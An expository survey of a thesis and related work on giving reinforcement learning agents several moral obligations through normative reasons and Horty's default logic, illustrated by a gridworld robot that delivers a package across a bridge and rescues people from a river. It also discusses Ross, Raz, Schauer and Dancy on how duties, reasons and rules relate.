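# Representing several moral obligations through a single action-guiding norm in reinforcement learning agents

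## Learning agents, their duties and the bridge example

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. Everything the agent acts on is called its environment. The method suits tasks that take many steps, such as steering a robot through a building, because the designer can reward the result and let the agent learn the steps that lead to it.

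An agent that works among people must consider more than its task. A delivery robot should not knock anyone over on the way, and most people would say that it should stop for someone in mortal danger if nobody else can help. Machine ethics, the field that studies how artificial agents could behave ethically, treats such demands as moral obligations, or duties. A single situation can give rise to several duties. Some conflict, and others overlap so heavily that one instruction seems to cover them all. For example, a robot told to get people out of the water as fast as possible would seem to also fulfil the duty to get them out before they drown, so a designer might give it only the first instruction.

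### The bridge

In *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Dargasz (2025) studies such duties in a small invented world. A narrow bridge crosses a river between a northern and a southern shore, and a robot has to pick up a package in the north and deliver it in the south. People also move around the area. The robot can push them into the river by running into them on the bridge, and some fall in by themselves. Only the robot can get them out, and in the standard version anyone who stays in the water too long drowns.

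Dargasz simulated this world on a grid. The smallest map is seven squares by seven, with two rows of land at the top, two at the bottom and three rows of water between them. In the basic layout, a single bridge, one square wide, runs down the middle. One person walks across it. Another walks along the southern shore to a dangerous square at the right-hand edge, falls in, and drowns fifteen time steps later unless the robot rescues them. In each time step, the robot moves one square left, right, up or down, stays where it is, or pulls a person out of a neighbouring water square.

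Most of this setup is adjustable. A larger map has three bridges. A collision can push a person into the water every time or only half of the time. Drowning can also happen at random, with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so there is no fixed deadline. In another setting, nobody drowns and people stay in the water until the robot fetches them, which removes the deadline but keeps the need for help. In the tests, Dargasz also hid the countdown from the robot, so it had to act without knowing how long a person had left.

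### States, actions and rewards

To train an agent in such a world, a programmer writes the world down as a Markov decision process, a mathematical description of a problem in which one decision follows another. Its parts are these:

- The states, *S*, are all the situations that can occur. In the bare delivery task, with no people around, a state is just the robot's position.
- The actions, *A*, are the things the agent can do.
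- The transition probabilities, *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), give the chance that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. On an empty map they are all 0 or 1, since a move to the left always ends one square to the left. A collision that pushes someone in only half of the time brings in real chance.
- The reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′), attaches a number to each transition. For the delivery it is 1 on reaching the destination and 0 otherwise.
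- The initial distribution, μ, fixes the odds of starting in each state.
- The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

The word "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probability of what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on earlier events. The state must therefore contain everything that affects the future. Once there are people on the map, the robot's position is no longer enough, and Dargasz suggests adding a status for each person, consisting of their position and how much longer they can stay afloat. If the agent cannot observe that remaining time, the process is partially observable.

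A run through the world from start to finish, an episode, yields a sequence of rewards *r*₁, *r*₂, *r*₃ and so on, one for each action. The agent's aim is to make the discounted sum of them, the return, as large as it can on average:

*G* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

A delivery shows the effect of γ. The robot needs at least twelve moves to get from the top left corner of the small map to a destination in the bottom left corner, because it has to go round by the bridge. The reward of 1 comes with the twelfth move, so it is weighted by γ¹¹, which is about 0.31 when γ is 0.9, the value Dargasz used in training. A robot that took sixteen moves would get about 0.21. Discounting therefore makes the shorter route better, even though the reward function contains no term for speed. With γ at 1, both routes would earn exactly 1 and the agent would have no reason to prefer either. Likewise, an agent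 rewarded for getting people out of the water already has a reason to rescue them, and discounting adds a reason to do it soon.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy, π, picks one action π(*s*) for every state *s*, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the actions. The value of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return from that state onwards if it follows the policy. An optimal policy gives every state its highest possible value.

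Usually the agent does not know the transition probabilities, so it cannot calculate an optimal policy and has to learn one from experience. In a common method, Q-learning, it keeps an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the return that will follow if it takes action *a* in state *s* and acts as well as it can afterwards. After each step it moves this estimate some way towards

*r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)

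which is the reward it has just received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. At first only moves onto the destination earn anything, so only they acquire a value, close to 1. The moves that lead to the square before it then pick up 0.9 of that, the moves before those 0.81, and in this way the value spreads back across the bridge to the northern shore. During training the agent also takes some actions at random, since otherwise it might never find out that an untried route is better. After training it takes the action with the highest estimate. Where there are too many states for a table, as in the bridge world with people in it, a neural network supplies the estimates.

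### Labels for morally relevant facts

Nothing in an ordinary Markov decision process marks the states in which a person is in danger. One way to mark them is to use a labelled Markov decision process, which adds a set of statements and a function that assigns to each state the statements that are true in it. Dargasz uses the statements *B*, that a person is on the bridge, and *D*, that a person is drowning. A state can have either label, both, or neither.

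Unlike a reward, which is a number, a label is true or false, and the part of the agent that draws inferences can use it as a premise. Once a programmer has added rewards together, the total doesn't show what each was for. The simulation supplies the labels, but a real robot would have to work out from its sensors whether somebody was drowning or just swimming, and it would sometimes get this wrong.

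Labels are also coarse. *B* and *D* both hold while the robot is crossing the northern shore, several squares from anyone, and when it stands in front of the person on the bridge and its next step would push them in. The labels don't indicate how many steps a drowning person has left. Dargasz also words *D* loosely, sometimes as a person drowning and sometimes as a person being in the water. This makes no difference as long as everyone in the water will drown without help, but in the version where nobody drowns, whether *D* holds depends on the wording.

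### One duty on the bridge, three in the water

When someone is on the bridge, the robot has a duty not to push them off. This duty limits how the robot may deliver its package but lets it continue the delivery. The duty to rescue people in the water is more demanding because the robot must interrupt its delivery to go to them. Dargasz calls a duty like not pushing a moral constraint and a duty to rescue a moral goal.

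Near the end of the thesis, Dargasz distinguishes three duties that could all be described as "rescue people from the water". They are listed below alongside no pushing, with names added for convenience.

| Duty | What the robot must do | Fact behind it | When the robot has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pushing | Push nobody off the bridge | A person is on the bridge | As soon as it pushes someone in |
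| Prompt rescue | Get people out as fast as possible | A person is in the water | As soon as it takes a step that delays the rescue |
| Timely rescue | Get people out before they drown | A person is drowning | As soon as someone drowns |
| Eventual rescue | Get people out at some time | A person is in the water | At no particular moment, as long as a rescue is still possible |

The small map shows how much prompt, timely and eventual rescue can differ. Suppose a person falls in at the dangerous square while the robot stands on the northern shore, at the end of the bridge, and the bridge is clear. The robot reaches the square beside the person in seven moves and pulls them out with its eighth action. If it first stood still for four steps, it would need twelve, which is within the fifteen steps allowed for timely rescue but too slow for prompt rescue. The version without drowning has no deadline,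 so timely rescue does not apply, and a rescue after twelve steps or two hundred would satisfy eventual rescue. Computer scientists would call eventual rescue a liveness property, because no finite stretch of behaviour can violate it, and "nobody ever drowns" a safety property, because a single drowning violates it.

If someone is standing on the bridge in the robot's way, the robot may push them into the river as it moves towards the drowning person. It cannot both avoid pushing and carry out a prompt rescue, and people disagree about which duty should take priority. Dargasz calls this a moral dilemma in the everyday sense, without taking a side on whether a right answer exists.

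### Reasons, obligations and the norm in use

The robot's "duties" can mean several things. A normative reason is a fact that counts for or against an action, such as the fact that a person is in the water. Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues use much the same definition in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, which applies the same approach to agents that run on language models. An obligation is what the agent ought to do because of such a reason, for instance get the person out as fast as possible. In Dargasz's agent, a default rule of the form "if this fact holds, then normally this obligation holds" connects the two. The word "normally" is there because a stronger reason can outweigh a weaker one. An obligation may therefore hold only when one reason is considered alone, or it may be binding, which means that it still holds when all the reasons are considered.

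The action-guiding norm is the norm the agent actually uses to choose its next action, and it need not match the agent's duties. For example, a robot whose deliveries all happen to be on the northern shore never goes onto the bridge, so it never pushes anyone off and fully complies with the duty not to push. But nothing in its program concerns pushing, so it may push someone off once it has to make a delivery in the south.

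So an agent can do what a duty demands without having a rule, reward term or other component that represents the duty. An observer who sees a robot fulfill a duty cannot tell from that behavior alone whether the robot represents it.

### Where the question comes from

Suppose prompt rescue is the only norm about people in the water that a designer gives the robot. Acting on it may be enough to discharge all three rescue duties, since the same few moves may get a person out quickly, in time and for good. But prompt rescue may have to give way to no pushing, and the robot would then have no other norm about people in the water to act on. Having only this norm also limits later explanations of the robot's actions, because an explanation that draws on its rules can only include duties for which it has a rule.

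Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) began this work in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, which proposed building normative reasons into reinforcement learning agents and sketched a first bridge world to show how. In that version, the agent had a duty to wait in front of the bridge until anyone on it had crossed, and a duty to rescue anyone in the water, though the paper did not specify how fast. Dargasz then turned the proposal into a working agent, replaced the duty to wait with a duty not to push anyone, and took rescue to mean the fastest rescue.

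Dargasz reconsiders that last choice at the end of the thesis's eighth chapter, asking whether the robot might wait until the bridge is clear if it can still reach the drowning person in time. A robot that must rescue as fast as possible cannot wait. One that only has to rescue before the person drowns may be able to, but it has no instruction about someone who is stuck in the water and in no danger of drowning. Dargasz asks whether the second duty could replace the first, compares both with a duty to rescue people eventually, and leaves a fuller account of how such duties fit together to future research.

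## Philosophical accounts of moral reasons and of the norms that stand for them

Whether prompt rescue can stand in for the other rescue duties depends partly on what a duty is and what grounds it, and moral philosophers disagree about both. They wrote mostly about people, who make promises and set rules for each other, but much of what they say also applies to a robot on a bridge.

### Ross's prima facie duties

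Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, argued that two simpler theories do not fit what people believe on reflection. Immanuel Kant held that some duties, such as keeping promises, allow no exceptions for the sake of relieving distress. Ross objected that someone who has promised to meet a friend for a trivial purpose may break the appointment to prevent a serious accident. G. E. Moore held that the only duty is to produce as much good as possible, so every conflict of duties is settled by which act does more good. Ross doubted that there would be a duty to break a promise if keeping it would bring one person 1,000 units of good and breaking it would bring somebody else 1,001.

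Ross replaced them with a number of prima facie duties. An act is a prima facie duty if it is of a kind, such as keeping a promise, that would make it a duty proper if it were not also of another morally significant kind. Ross apologised for the Latin phrase, which means "at first sight", because a prima facie duty is a real feature of the situation and does not disappear on a closer look. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists five basic ones: to keep promises, to make up for past wrongs, to return services, to promote the general good and not to harm others.

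For Ross, an act is a prima facie duty because of one of its features, but a duty proper because of its whole nature. He compared this to gravity. A body tends to move towards another, but its actual movement depends on all the forces acting on it. Similarly, a step south on the bridge can tend to be wrong because it would push someone into the water, and tend to be right because it brings the robot closer to a drowning person.

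Ross thought that ethics has no formula for combining duties like the one physics has for adding forces. He considered the general principles self-evident, but the verdict in a particular case only a considered opinion, much like a judgement of a poem's overall beauty. He did offer rough weights, holding that not harming people is in general more binding than helping them, and that keeping a promise normally comes before doing good, unless the good is very great and the promise comparatively trivial.

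Ross also allowed that several features of one situation can each make the same act a prima facie duty. His example is obeying the law. Citizens owe obedience partly out of gratitude for what they have received from their country, partly because living there amounts to an implicit promise to obey, and partly because the laws serve the general good. "Obey the law" is one norm with three grounds, and it can still apply when one of them is missing. A pointless law serves no general good, but citizens have still implicitly promised to obey it. Someone who knew only the norm could not tell which of its grounds held in a given case. Similarly, a robot whose only norm about people in the water is to rescue them promptly could not tell from that norm which moral reasons for rescue applied.

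### The promised dinner and the drowning child

Writing for designers of reinforcement learning agents, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) distinguish overall from contributory moral categories in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*. An overall category, such as "required" or "impermissible", reflects every morally relevant feature of a situation and gives the final assessment. A contributory category, such as "a reason for" or "a reason against", contributes to that assessment without settling it.

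Their example, which goes back to the philosopher Peter Singer, is a person who can either keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner or save a drowning child. Overall, saving the child is required and going to dinner is impermissible. At the contributory level, the child's danger is a reason to stay and the promise is a reason to go. The child's danger is the weightier reason, but the promise still explains why the rescuer feels a need to apologise to the friend despite having done the right thing. Ross had already held that a person who rightly breaks a promise feels compunction, though not shame or repentance, and has a duty to make it up to the other person somehow.

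The overall verdict alone does not explain any of this. A passer-by with no dinner plans would also be required to save the child, but would owe nobody an apology. Similarly, suppose the robot on the bridge rightly pushes someone into the river on its way to a drowning person. The person it pushed still has a complaint that someone who slipped would not have.

The distinction is just as useful when all the reasons agree. If someone is drowning and the bridge is clear, the overall verdict is "go", and it would still be "go" if only one of the three rescue duties applied.

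### Reasons as facts that count in favour

Many philosophers now put Ross's idea in terms of reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one reading, which it calls controversial, on which a prima facie duty is simply a moral reason for or against an act. The agent designers' definition of a reason is close to those of T. M. Scanlon in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) and Derek Parfit in *On What Matters* (2011). Both philosophers apply the notion to attitudes as well as actions, and neither thinks "counting in favour" can be defined in simpler terms.

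On this view, the reason is the fact itself, not anyone's belief about it. If someone is drowning behind the robot, there is a reason to rescue them even if the robot has not detected them. The reason also does not depend on what anyone wants, so it would exist even if the robot's only goal were to deliver its package.

Scanlon and Parfit both belong to the "reasons first" programme. As Knoks and Slavkovik describe it, its supporters treat the notion of a reason as basic and analyse other normative notions in terms of it. On this view, for instance, what a person ought to do is what they have most reason to do. Scanlon extends this to value by holding that to call something good is to say that it has other properties that provide reasons to respond to it in certain ways. Dargasz uses the label for a narrower claim, that there is no informative account of what makes a fact a reason. Someone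 could accept this narrower claim and still deny that goodness reduces to reasons. The agent designs require only the assumption that an agent's obligations follow from its reasons, which a philosopher can accept while thinking that the reasons themselves depend on something deeper, such as valuable ends.

It is less clear that a robot can have reasons at all. Graff argues in *Decision-makers without Reasons* that current AI systems have no moral reasons because they do not share in the human "form of life", although systems that respond to morally relevant features may be feasible in limited domains. This matters little in the bridge example, because even if the drowning person's danger is not a reason for the robot, it is certainly a reason for the people who built and deployed the robot to make it go to the rescue.

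### One norm in place of several reasons

People usually follow norms rather than weigh every reason afresh. Joseph Raz gave the best-known account of how a norm relates to the reasons around it. In *Practical Reason and Norms* (1999, first published in 1975), he says that a rule requiring an act is both a reason to perform the act and an exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on some of the competing considerations. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains that Raz understood some obligations in the same way and called them "protected reasons".

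A promise to meet a friend is a reason to turn up, and it also excludes tiredness or a more attractive invitation as reasons for staying away. Because these considerations are excluded rather than outweighed, ten of them together have no more effect than one. But the exclusion has limits. In an example of Heuer's, a person has promised to have lunch with a friend, but an elderly relative urgently needs help. The relative's need may defeat the promise even if helping is not itself an obligation, so a protected reason is not necessarily a very strong one.

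In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz added an idea relevant to whether one norm can replace several. Suppose two people take a dispute to an arbitrator, who considers the arguments on both sides and decides. The decision is meant to reflect those arguments and replace them. If the two people then weighed the decision together with the original arguments, they would count the same things twice. A designer could think of prompt rescue as a norm that similarly sums up the dangers of being in the river, so that the robot acts on it without weighing those dangers again.

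Raz's account also limits what the norm can replace. The arbitrator's decision replaces only the considerations it was supposed to reflect. A designer who arrives at prompt rescue by thinking about people in the water has not yet considered the person on the bridge, so prompt rescue could replace the other reasons for getting people out, but not the reason against pushing someone in.

Frederick Schauer's *Playing by the Rules* (1991) is about the drawbacks of using a norm in this way. One example is a restaurant that bans dogs because they disturb customers. The ban covers too many cases, since it keeps out a quiet guide dog, and too few, since it does nothing about noisy people. Any rule that picks out cases by a simple description will have both faults to some degree. A rule also works as a rule only if people follow it even when doing so does not serve its purpose, because otherwise they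 are acting on the purpose instead of the rule.

If the purpose of the prompt rescue norm is to prevent drowning, the norm is too broad because it requires the agent to go immediately to someone who could easily wait four more steps. It is also too narrow because it does not apply to a person who is about to walk onto the dangerous square but is not yet in the water.

The philosopher J. J. C. Smart used the term "rule-worship" for an old objection to following rules. The objection is that a rule is unnecessary when it agrees with the reasons behind it, and that following it when it disagrees with them looks irrational, because doing so means acting against the better reasons.

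Raz answers that people who judge each case for themselves often judge badly. In his example, Ann hears late one evening about an investment that she must accept or refuse by midnight. She is tired and does not trust her judgement, so she declines to consider the offer on its merits, without claiming that it is a bad one. If she makes this her rule, she may well do better by the standard of her own reasons. Dargasz's robot is in a comparable situation because it cannot observe how long a person has left before drowning. Going at once is likely to prevent more drownings than guessing how long it is safe to wait. But this defence of prompt rescue depends on the robot's ignorance. If the robot could see the countdown, it would know when waiting was harmless, and the objection would return.

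Schauer concedes more to the objection, accepting that following a rule may be unreasonable for the person facing a particular case. The rule's author can still have good grounds for wanting everyone to follow it, because people who feel free to make exceptions also make some they shouldn't. This argument fits robots fairly well, since a designer chooses the rule and the robot does not decide whether to comply. The choice then depends on whether the robot would do more harm by always following the rule or by making its own exceptions, which the designer can try to estimate in tests. Schauer's argument justifies installing the rule, but it does not make the robot's action right in cases where following the rule is unreasonable.

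Other critics reject exclusion itself. Daniel Whiting argues that people cannot choose which reasons they act for, and Noam Gur argues that it is unreasonable to disregard a valid reason completely. Whiting's objection has little force against a program, because a designer can withhold a fact from the part that draws inferences. Gur's is harder to answer, because the withheld fact remains unavailable even on the rare occasion when it is important.

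### When the same fact changes sides

Jonathan Dancy rejects Ross's assumption that a promise always counts for something. Tsu's *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness* summarises Dancy's holism about reasons as the view that a feature that is a reason for an act in one context may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it. For example, the fact that a statement is a lie normally counts against making it, but may count in favour of making it in a game of bluffing.

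Dancy's *Moral Reasons* (1993) gives the example of someone who borrows a book from a friend and then discovers that the friend stole it from a library. Normally, having borrowed a book from someone is a reason to return it to them. Dancy says that here it is no reason at all, rather than a reason outweighed by the library's claim. An "enabler", in Dancy's terms, is a background condition that must hold for a consideration to be a reason. For example, a promise may be a reason to act only if nobody extracted it by threats, though the absence of threats does not itself favour keeping the promise.

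A reason outweighed by a stronger one and a reason that was never in force can lead to the same verdict, but they differ in what the person owes afterwards. Someone who misses dinner with a friend to save a child owes the friend an apology, while someone who breaks a promise made at gunpoint owes none. An agent that can represent only the defeat of one reason by another will treat the two cases alike and may apologise when it doesn't owe an apology.

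Dancy concludes that morality does not depend on principles, a position called particularism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* distinguishes this position from the rejection of absolute principles, which are principles that make all acts of a certain type wrong overall. A default rule against breaking promises is not absolute, so a justified broken promise does not refute it. But Dancy also rejects contributory principles, under which a feature always counts the same way for or against an act, and a default rule is much closer to those.

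Berker (2007), in *Particular Reasons*, takes particularists to deny that there is any finite statement of when a fact gives rise to a reason or of how reasons combine into a verdict. A reason theory of the kind that Dargasz's agent uses is an attempt to state both, with default rules for when facts give rise to reasons and a ranking for how those reasons combine. Berker thinks that particularists have undermined their own notion of a reason, since they cannot show that a reason for an act always contributes in favour of it. Lechler, in *Do Particularists Have a Coherent Notion of a Reason for Action?*, replies that particularists can speak of reasons without knowing that reasons always contribute in this way.

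In Cullity and Holton's *Particularism and Moral Theory*, Cullity defends an intermediate position, a weak particularism on which some considerations can favour an act in one case and count against it in another, while others always count the same way. This suggests that designers should be careful about which facts they put into a default rule. "A person is drowning" is a good candidate for a fact that always favours rescue, but "a person is in the water" is not, because the person may be enjoying a swim. A designer can narrow the premise to "in the water and unable to get out", but a holist will answer that another exception can always turn up. In a grid world, the designer controls every fact and could in principle list every exception, but nobody could be sure of having done so for a real river.

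Even if every default rule is sound, ranking them in a fixed order causes a further problem, whether or not one accepts particularism. Ross held that keeping a promise usually takes priority over doing good, but sometimes does not, depending on how much is at stake. Knoks and Slavkovik object to fixed orderings of moral values for the same reason. The child's welfare matters more than the promised dinner, but the relative importance of welfare and promises might be reversed in other situations. A designer could meet this objection by writing separate rules for trivial and solemn promises and ranking each one separately.

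Holism is harder to accommodate. Suppose that the bridge is about to collapse and the water below is calm. The fact that a push would land someone in the river normally counts against pushing them, but here it may count in favour. Re-ranking the rule against pushing can't correct this, because the rule still treats that fact as a reason not to push. John Horty, whose formal theory the agents use, also developed a version in which priorities can vary and some reasons can exclude others, but Baum and colleagues chose the version with fixed priorities.

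### Whether reasons commit a designer to a moral theory

The agent designs draw on only part of this philosophy. Dargasz cites Raz's book on how reasons guide, explain and justify behaviour, and takes the formalism from Horty. Jahn and colleagues cite Raz, Dancy and Mark Schroeder, another supporter of the "reasons first" programme. Baum and colleagues cite Horty and some recent papers on what normative reasons are. None of them cites Ross, Scanlon, Parfit or Schauer, whose ideas help assess the agents but are not part of their design.

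Dargasz argues that an agent that learns morality through rewards is tied to consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of acts make them right or wrong, and that an agent that follows a set of rules is tied to deontology, which judges acts by whether they conform to rules or principles. An agent that acts on reasons is supposed to avoid both commitments, because people of any moral outlook use reasons, including people who have no moral theory.

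Knoks and Slavkovik point out that moral explanations have two layers. If someone asks why a person ought to donate to Doctors Without Borders, a good answer is that people are dying. If they then ask why that is a reason, a utilitarian will mention bad consequences and a Kantian a failure to respect people's dignity. The first answer is compatible with both. Likewise, a programmer can write "if a person is drowning, then normally rescue them" without deciding between Kant, Moore and Ross.

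But the agreement ends where duties conflict. Ross thought that not harming people is generally more binding than helping them, whereas Dargasz's agent learns to always put rescuing people before not pushing them. This is a moral position, and many people would reject it. Dargasz replies that the ranking comes from the moral judge, the source of feedback during training, and not from the framework. The framework is then neutral before training, but any agent trained in it takes a moral position. In the experiments the judge was a set of rules written in advance, which Dargasz admits is in tension with the aim of doing without an ethical ground truth. Dargasz plans for people to take over the role, perhaps including ethicists, and warns that if public opinion alone decided, the system might rest on unexamined moral relativism.

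Even when empty, the framework produces an agent closer to deontology than to consequentialism, although it was meant to leave both open. Dargasz acknowledges that the agent cannot take into account how likely its actions are to succeed. In one test, a person in the water had a 30 per cent chance of drowning at each step, and the robot usually came too late. Its ranking stayed the same, although a consequentialist would surely consider how slim the chance of a rescue was before risking a push. Dargasz notes that such strictness invites the charge of fanaticism often made against deontology, which is that it holds to a rule even when this leads to catastrophe.

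Graff's formal model partly corrects this by attaching numbers to facts and default rules so that reasons can add up, which Horty's ranking does not allow. However, this would put off philosophers who doubt that reasons can always be added.

Particularists also have an objection. Jahn and colleagues cite Dancy to support the claim that reasons require no single ethical ground truth. In the same passage, they say that what counts as a reason typically stays the same across contexts, and that harm is a reason against an action in both therapy and transport. They also say that new situations may bring new defeaters but will leave the underlying theory intact. Ross could agree with most of this, but Dancy could not, because he holds that a fact can be a reason in one context and not in another. Defeaters don't account for this, since they explain only how a reason is overridden.

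Baum and colleagues distinguish between actions supported by the reasons an agent has and actions supported by the reasons there actually are. This distinction helps show where neutrality remains. An agent with badly chosen rules can still meet the first standard perfectly, but judging whether it meets the second requires a view on which reasons are good and which of them matter more.

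## Deriving binding obligations from reasons, and learning the reasons

An agent with several reasons needs a way to work out what it ought to do. Baum et al. and Dargasz took their method from John Horty, who described it in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007) and expanded it in a 2012 book with the same title. The method is a form of default logic, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter introduced in 1980 to handle conclusions that normally hold but have exceptions.

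In default logic, unlike ordinary logic, a new premise can cancel an old conclusion. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, give the example of someone who hears that Tweety is a bird and concludes that Tweety can fly, then hears that Tweety is a penguin and withdraws that conclusion. Obligations can lapse in the same way. For example, a robot that ought not to push the person on the bridge may lose that obligation when somebody else starts to drown.

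### Facts, rules and a ranking

Horty's fixed-priority default theory has three parts, ⟨*W*, 𝒟, <⟩:

- *W* is the set of background facts. In the bridge world it contains the labels that are true in the current state. When two duties are incompatible, it also contains a statement that the robot cannot fulfil both.
- 𝒟 is the set of default rules, each of the form *X* → *Y*. The premise *X* is the reason and the conclusion *Y* is what it supports.
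- The ranking, <, orders the rules. If δ < δ′, then δ′ has the higher priority. No rule outranks itself, and if δ₃ outranks δ₂ and δ₂ outranks δ₁, then δ₃ outranks δ₁.

Some pairs of rules may be unranked. Horty says this could be because the reasons are too different to compare or because they are equally strong. "Fixed-priority" means that the ranking is the same in every situation.

The rules and the ranking make up the agent's reason theory, which it carries from one state to the next. The background facts can change at every step.

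### Which rules are binding

A scenario, *S*, is any selection of the rules, including none or all of them. It represents a possible choice of which reasons to act on. Horty tests a scenario by asking which rules would be binding if a reasoner accepted it. In the definitions below, Prem(δ) and Conc(δ) are the premise and conclusion of a rule δ, Conc(*S*) is the set of conclusions of the rules in *S*, and ⊢ means "logically implies".

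- A rule δ is *triggered* if *W* ∪ Conc(*S*) ⊢ Prem(δ), so its premise holds.
- It is *conflicted* if *W* ∪ Conc(*S*) ⊢ ¬Conc(δ), so the scenario excludes its conclusion.
- It is *defeated* if some triggered rule δ′ has a higher priority and *W* ∪ {Conc(δ′)} ⊢ ¬Conc(δ), so a stronger reason supports something incompatible with it.
- It is *binding* if it is triggered and neither conflicted nor defeated.

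A scenario *S* is *proper* if it contains exactly the rules that are binding in it, that is, if *S* = Binding(*S*). Its *belief set* is everything that follows logically from the background facts and the conclusions of its rules.

The definition of "triggered" includes Conc(*S*) because one rule can supply the premise of another. For example, Eric's statement that Tweety is a bird is a reason to believe it, and that conclusion is a reason to believe that Tweety can fly. But including Conc(*S*) also allows a rule to support itself. If *A* → *A* is the only rule and there are no facts, the scenario containing it still passes the test and yields *A*. The bridge agents avoid such loops because their rules have labels as premises and kinds of action as conclusions.

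### The bridge dilemma by hand

Suppose someone is drowning while someone else stands on the bridge, directly in the robot's way. *W* then contains *B* (a person is on the bridge), *D* (a person is drowning) and the statement that the robot cannot fulfil both no pushing and prompt rescue. The robot has two rules:

δ₁: *B* → no pushing

δ₂: *D* → prompt rescue

Two rules give four scenarios, and both rules are triggered in all of them because *W* contains both premises.

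| Scenario | Conflicted rules | Binding rules, no ranking | Binding rules, δ₂ ranked above δ₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | None | δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₂ |
| δ₁ only | δ₂ | δ₁ (proper) | None |
| δ₂ only | δ₁ | δ₂ (proper) | δ₂ (proper) |
| δ₁ and δ₂ | δ₁ and δ₂ | None | None |

Without a ranking, the robot has two acceptable answers, because each rule on its own gives a proper scenario. The empty scenario fails because it leaves out two rules that would be binding. The scenario with both rules fails because it contradicts *W*, and in ordinary logic a contradiction implies everything, including the negation of each duty.

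Once δ₂ ranks above δ₁, it defeats δ₁ in every row, and the only proper scenario contains just δ₂. The robot then has a binding obligation to carry out a prompt rescue and is not bound to avoid pushing.

The ranking makes no difference when the duties are compatible. If the robot is still several squares from the bridge, its next step towards the drowning person does not push anyone. *W* then contains only *B* and *D*, and the only proper scenario includes both rules.

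Testing every scenario is easy with two rules, but each additional rule doubles the number of scenarios, and twenty rules give more than a million. A designer can reduce that number by ignoring rules whose premises are false in the current state.

### Two accounts of what the agent ought to do

Horty's book gives two accounts of what an agent ought to do when there are several proper scenarios. On the conflict account, the agent ought to do *Y* if *Y* is in at least one of the belief sets. On the disjunctive account, it ought to do *Y* only if *Y* is in every belief set.

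In the unranked dilemma, the conflict account obliges the robot both to avoid pushing and to rescue promptly, though it cannot do both. The disjunctive account imposes neither obligation separately but requires the robot to do one or the other, because "no pushing or prompt rescue" follows from each duty and is therefore in both belief sets. Once the rules are ranked, only one proper scenario remains and the two accounts agree.

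Baum et al. and Dargasz both swap these definitions, using "every" in the conflict account and "any" in the disjunctive one. The mistake does not affect their agents, because both works adopt the disjunctive account and their formula for the agent's overall obligation joins the proper scenarios with "or", as Horty's version requires.

Both accounts are designed to stop a conflict from producing absurd obligations. In an example from Nair and Horty, you ought to meet Sam for a drink and also ought not to. If whatever follows from an obligation is also obligatory, then you ought to meet Sam or throw Sam into a canal. If you can also combine any two obligations that are consistent with each other, then adding the obligation not to meet Sam implies that you ought to throw Sam into a canal. The conflict account blocks this by not combining obligations from different belief sets. On the disjunctive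 account, the two conflicting obligations never arise.

Belief sets still contain statements that are not obligations. They include the background facts, so treating every belief as an obligation would imply that a person ought to be drowning. When rescue takes precedence in the dilemma, the belief set also contains the negation of "no pushing", which would give the robot a duty to push someone. The agents avoid this by taking their obligations only from the conclusions of the rules in the proper scenario.

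### The agent's algorithm

Dargasz's agent starts without any rules or ranking. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Read the current state and its labels.
2. Build *W* from the labels, any general knowledge the designer has supplied, and a statement for each set of duties that have no next action in common.
3. Compute the proper scenarios.
4. If there are several, pick one at random.
5. If the chosen scenario contains a moral goal, such as prompt rescue, take the next action from a policy trained for that goal. Otherwise, filter out the actions that would violate a moral constraint and choose the best remaining action for the delivery.
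6. If the moral judge objects, receive a correction (φ, *X*), where φ is the duty the agent should have fulfilled and *X* is the fact that grounds it.
7. Add the rule *X* → φ if it is missing, and rank it above every rule in the scenario just acted on.
8. Add any further rankings that follow from the existing ones.

The earlier version by Baum and colleagues has no general knowledge in *W* and treats goals and constraints alike. It also lacks the last step, so an agent that has learned to rank δ₂ above δ₁ and δ₃ above δ₂ would still choose at random between δ₁ and δ₃.

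The agent checks which duties are compatible before it decides which are binding. In Nair and Horty's example of why this order matters, someone on the way to lunch with Emma sees Max drowning in a canal. If they first decided that they ought to meet Emma and rescue Max, they might infer that they can do both, since nobody is obliged to do the impossible.

The moral judge could be a person, a group or a program. Baum and colleagues point out that people naturally give this kind of feedback, as in "you should have pulled her out, she was drowning". Their proposed program derives the duties and reasons that apply in the state and checks whether the agent's last action fits all the duties. If it doesn't, the program returns a missed duty and its reason. If the action fits, the program returns nothing, even if the agent chose the action for an unrelated reason.

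For example, suppose a robot with no rules is carrying its package south when someone falls into the water at the right-hand end of the southern shore. The delivery and the rescue both require crossing the bridge, so the judge has no reason to object until the two routes diverge. When the robot continues with its delivery, the judge returns (prompt rescue, *D*), and the robot adds δ₂. On another day, with nobody in the water, the robot pushes someone off the bridge and learns δ₁. Neither correction creates a ranking, because the robot was not acting on any rule.

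The robot now faces its first dilemma. If it picks δ₁, a judge who puts rescue first corrects it, and the robot then ranks δ₂ above δ₁. If it picks δ₂, the judge makes no correction, so the robot learns nothing. When each dilemma involves a single choice, the robot has a 1 in 32 chance of still lacking the ranking after five dilemmas.

### Random choices at every step

Dargasz has the agent choose at random so that it cannot get stuck between equally good options, like Buridan's ass between two piles of hay. But the agent chooses again at every step, so it can waver between options.

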